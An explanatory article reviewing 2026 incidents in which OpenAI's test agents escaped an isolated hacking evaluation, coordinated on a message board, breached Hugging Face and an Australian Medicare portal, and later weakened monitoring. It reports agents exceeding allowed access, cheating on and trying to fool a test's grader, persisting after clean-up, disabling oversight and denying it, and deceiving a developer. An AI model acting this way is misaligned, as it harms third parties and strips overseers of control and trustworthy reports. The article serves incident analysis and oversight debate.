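Developers lost control of AI agents several times in 2026, so researchers can now study real incidents as well as simulations. In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an independent account based on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

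Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the attack. The records were also too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

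### How the attack spread

On 7 July OpenAI resumed a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some agents exploited security flaws in software they shared, which let them reach the internet and exchange messages. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model OpenAI had never intended to release.

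Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on their message board. The number rose to 76 after six hours and to about 1,200 by the end of 13 July. Many of the later arrivals came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents active on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several server clusters in under 13 hours.

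The message board turned separate tests into a tightly coupled system. If the agents had stayed isolated, one agent's discovery could not have helped another, and no failure would have triggered another. The agents' doubts did not spread as well as their discoveries. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that refused to join because the attack was unethical. Another agent hesitated for the same reason, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

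The test contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198, some of which were impossible. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. But they had read a description of the test and concluded that the grading program would also check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the program did not include.

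The agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Someone who knew that they were pursuing a high score and how OpenAI graded the test would have predicted that they would submit them. That prediction would have failed because the agents were wrong about the test.

### When OpenAI noticed

An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and on 20 July it found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. However, its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier.

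| Date | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July incident remain unaware of the board's significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have administrator access to a shared service | They take the service offline, and testing resumes on 7 July |
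| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security breach | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | Another alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | It informs Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 21 July | The public learns that OpenAI's agents were involved | |

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had detected at least one escape before the attack and let testing continue. The state also counts 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 16 July, whereas OpenAI dates the breach of Hugging Face's main systems to 11–13 July. The state's longer period may include preparations and failed attempts.

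The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face only after finding some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and found that they had already been cancelled. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

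The alert came eight days after the first break-in on 11 July, about 15 times as long as the 13 hours the agents needed to spread across Hugging Face's clusters. A faster alarm would not have been enough, because staff had decided that an alarm on 27 June did not require them to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is much shorter than 13 hours, but the 30 minutes begin only after a monitor detects something.

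### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs, because so many agents were unlikely to exhaust their computing budgets at once. They do not know what it was. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. OpenAI had not yet recognised the attack, so there is no evidence that the company deliberately ended it.

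Agents stayed active inside OpenAI for another week. On 19 July, some agents running a different model regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping an agent therefore does not necessarily undo its work, and a later agent may be able to continue it.

A clean-up on 5 and 6 July erased the agents' first message board, but agents built a new one within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down the areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that all work using the research model's family of models had stopped, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

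### Longer delays

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents also gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody discovered this until August, at least 44 days later, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. In the Hugging Face case, the equivalent delays were eight and nine days, and Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion itself.

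The Medicare case had two delays with different causes. Better monitoring could have led to the intrusion being discovered sooner, but after the discovery at least ten more days passed before the government was told. An organisation that does not know about an intrusion cannot check what the intruder saw or block the route they used.

In another case, outsiders made public an incident that OpenAI already knew about. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Some of the agent activity there dated from May. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Gibson's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*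 (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed six more incidents later that month and updated its rules for reporting them.

Nobody has a reliable count of loss-of-control incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in all, Hindustan Times reports. METR's more selective list has 44 in total, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The two organisations must be counting very different things. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that there may be much more severe cases that companies did not report or catch.

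### Pauses and calls to slow down

By 26 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

On 20 September another agent escaped during a training session. Five days later OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. The same day it disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). California alleges that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October.

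A pause of two weeks or less does little to slow progress. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 3% in five days and 8% in two weeks. A pause this short is useful mainly if engineers use it to fix the safeguards, so how well the safeguards work when development resumes matters more than the length of the pause.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the finished model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a release protects customers, but the model that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for them, and a similar escape could still happen while a developer is testing a model.

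The same gap affects some proposals for regulation. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail safety and control tests. Such a law would not have covered the July tests unless it also set rules for how developers run them. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, which would address the gap more directly. He also called for international cooperation and for companies to coordinate the pace of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too.

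OpenAI has since given METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, Inc. Russia reports. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models are sabotaging oversight. It can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold confidential material. The major companies also signed an agreement at the White House to develop AI responsibly, but it is not binding, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

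In a further disclosure on 18 November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. OpenAI had failed to predict what its agent would do, but the agent did no harm, so the incident is weak evidence of a loss of control.

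### Did people lose control?

Stuart Russell, who counts these events as significant losses of control, said that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to the agents. OpenAI's report confirms that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, but its engineers kept enough control to remove the agents' accounts and rebuild the cluster.

Others see ordinary failures of testing and security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the warning signs OpenAI missed. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and did not use its reasoning monitors in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that ChatGPT's safeguards can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise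 infrastructure in this test.

OpenAI reported both findings itself. It also used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the monitors may do less well against an unfamiliar kind of attack. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small at this scale. If, for example, 2% of agents would try to compromise infrastructure without the safeguards, one in 5,000 would still try with them, or about six in a test of 30,000 agents. If those six could share their discoveries, one success might be enough.

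Some of Anthropic's incidents fit this second view better. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which it had mistakenly connected tests to the internet. In one, a model reached a real business with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. A mistaken connection explains less about a case at the UK's AI Security Institute. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that an agent there invented several people to persuade a software developer to accept malicious code.

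Techdirt objects to calling such agents "rogue" because human terms obscure what happened. A Hugging Face employee similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is a good reason not to infer hostility, but the official definitions of loss of control don't include motives. A falling stick can be out of control without having any. Weak monitoring partly explains how OpenAI lost control, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI kept it.

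The UN panel defines losing control as being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control from about 8 July, when agents regained internet access, until at least 20 July. For most of that time the agents were uncontrolled rather than uncontrollable, because staff could stop them once they tried. But staff could not yet do so reliably, as shown by the failed clean-up in early July and the version they missed until 29 July.

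The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition of loss of control, under which regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. This case does not meet that definition because the agents' models ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could stop them by stopping its machines. Regaining control would be much harder if a model were running on computers that its developer could not find or switch off. Some of the harm in this case may still be permanent, since Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials but could not delete the agents' copies of its private data.

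California says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing and had made only 27 cases public. OpenAI replied that every major AI company has identified the same problem. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the state's allegations and that, according to the state, OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell how many of the incidents resembled the one involving Hugging Face and how many were as harmless as the unused email scripts.

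In August OpenAI began to require monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If weak monitoring was the main problem, incidents should then have become smaller and shorter. The escape on 20 September gives this view some support, because it involved one agent and OpenAI responded within five days, but it also shows that an agent could still get out. Monitoring is also a poor remedy if agents can disable it, and in October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring and that one of them had denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

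An independent team could test the two explanations by running the July model again in a securely isolated copy of the test, giving some agents only solvable tasks, some the safeguards used in ChatGPT, and some both. If attempts to escape almost disappeared, the design of the test would explain most of what happened. If many agents still tried, the main cause would be the model and its training. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment because they had no access to the model. METR wants outside investigators of the worst incidents to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.
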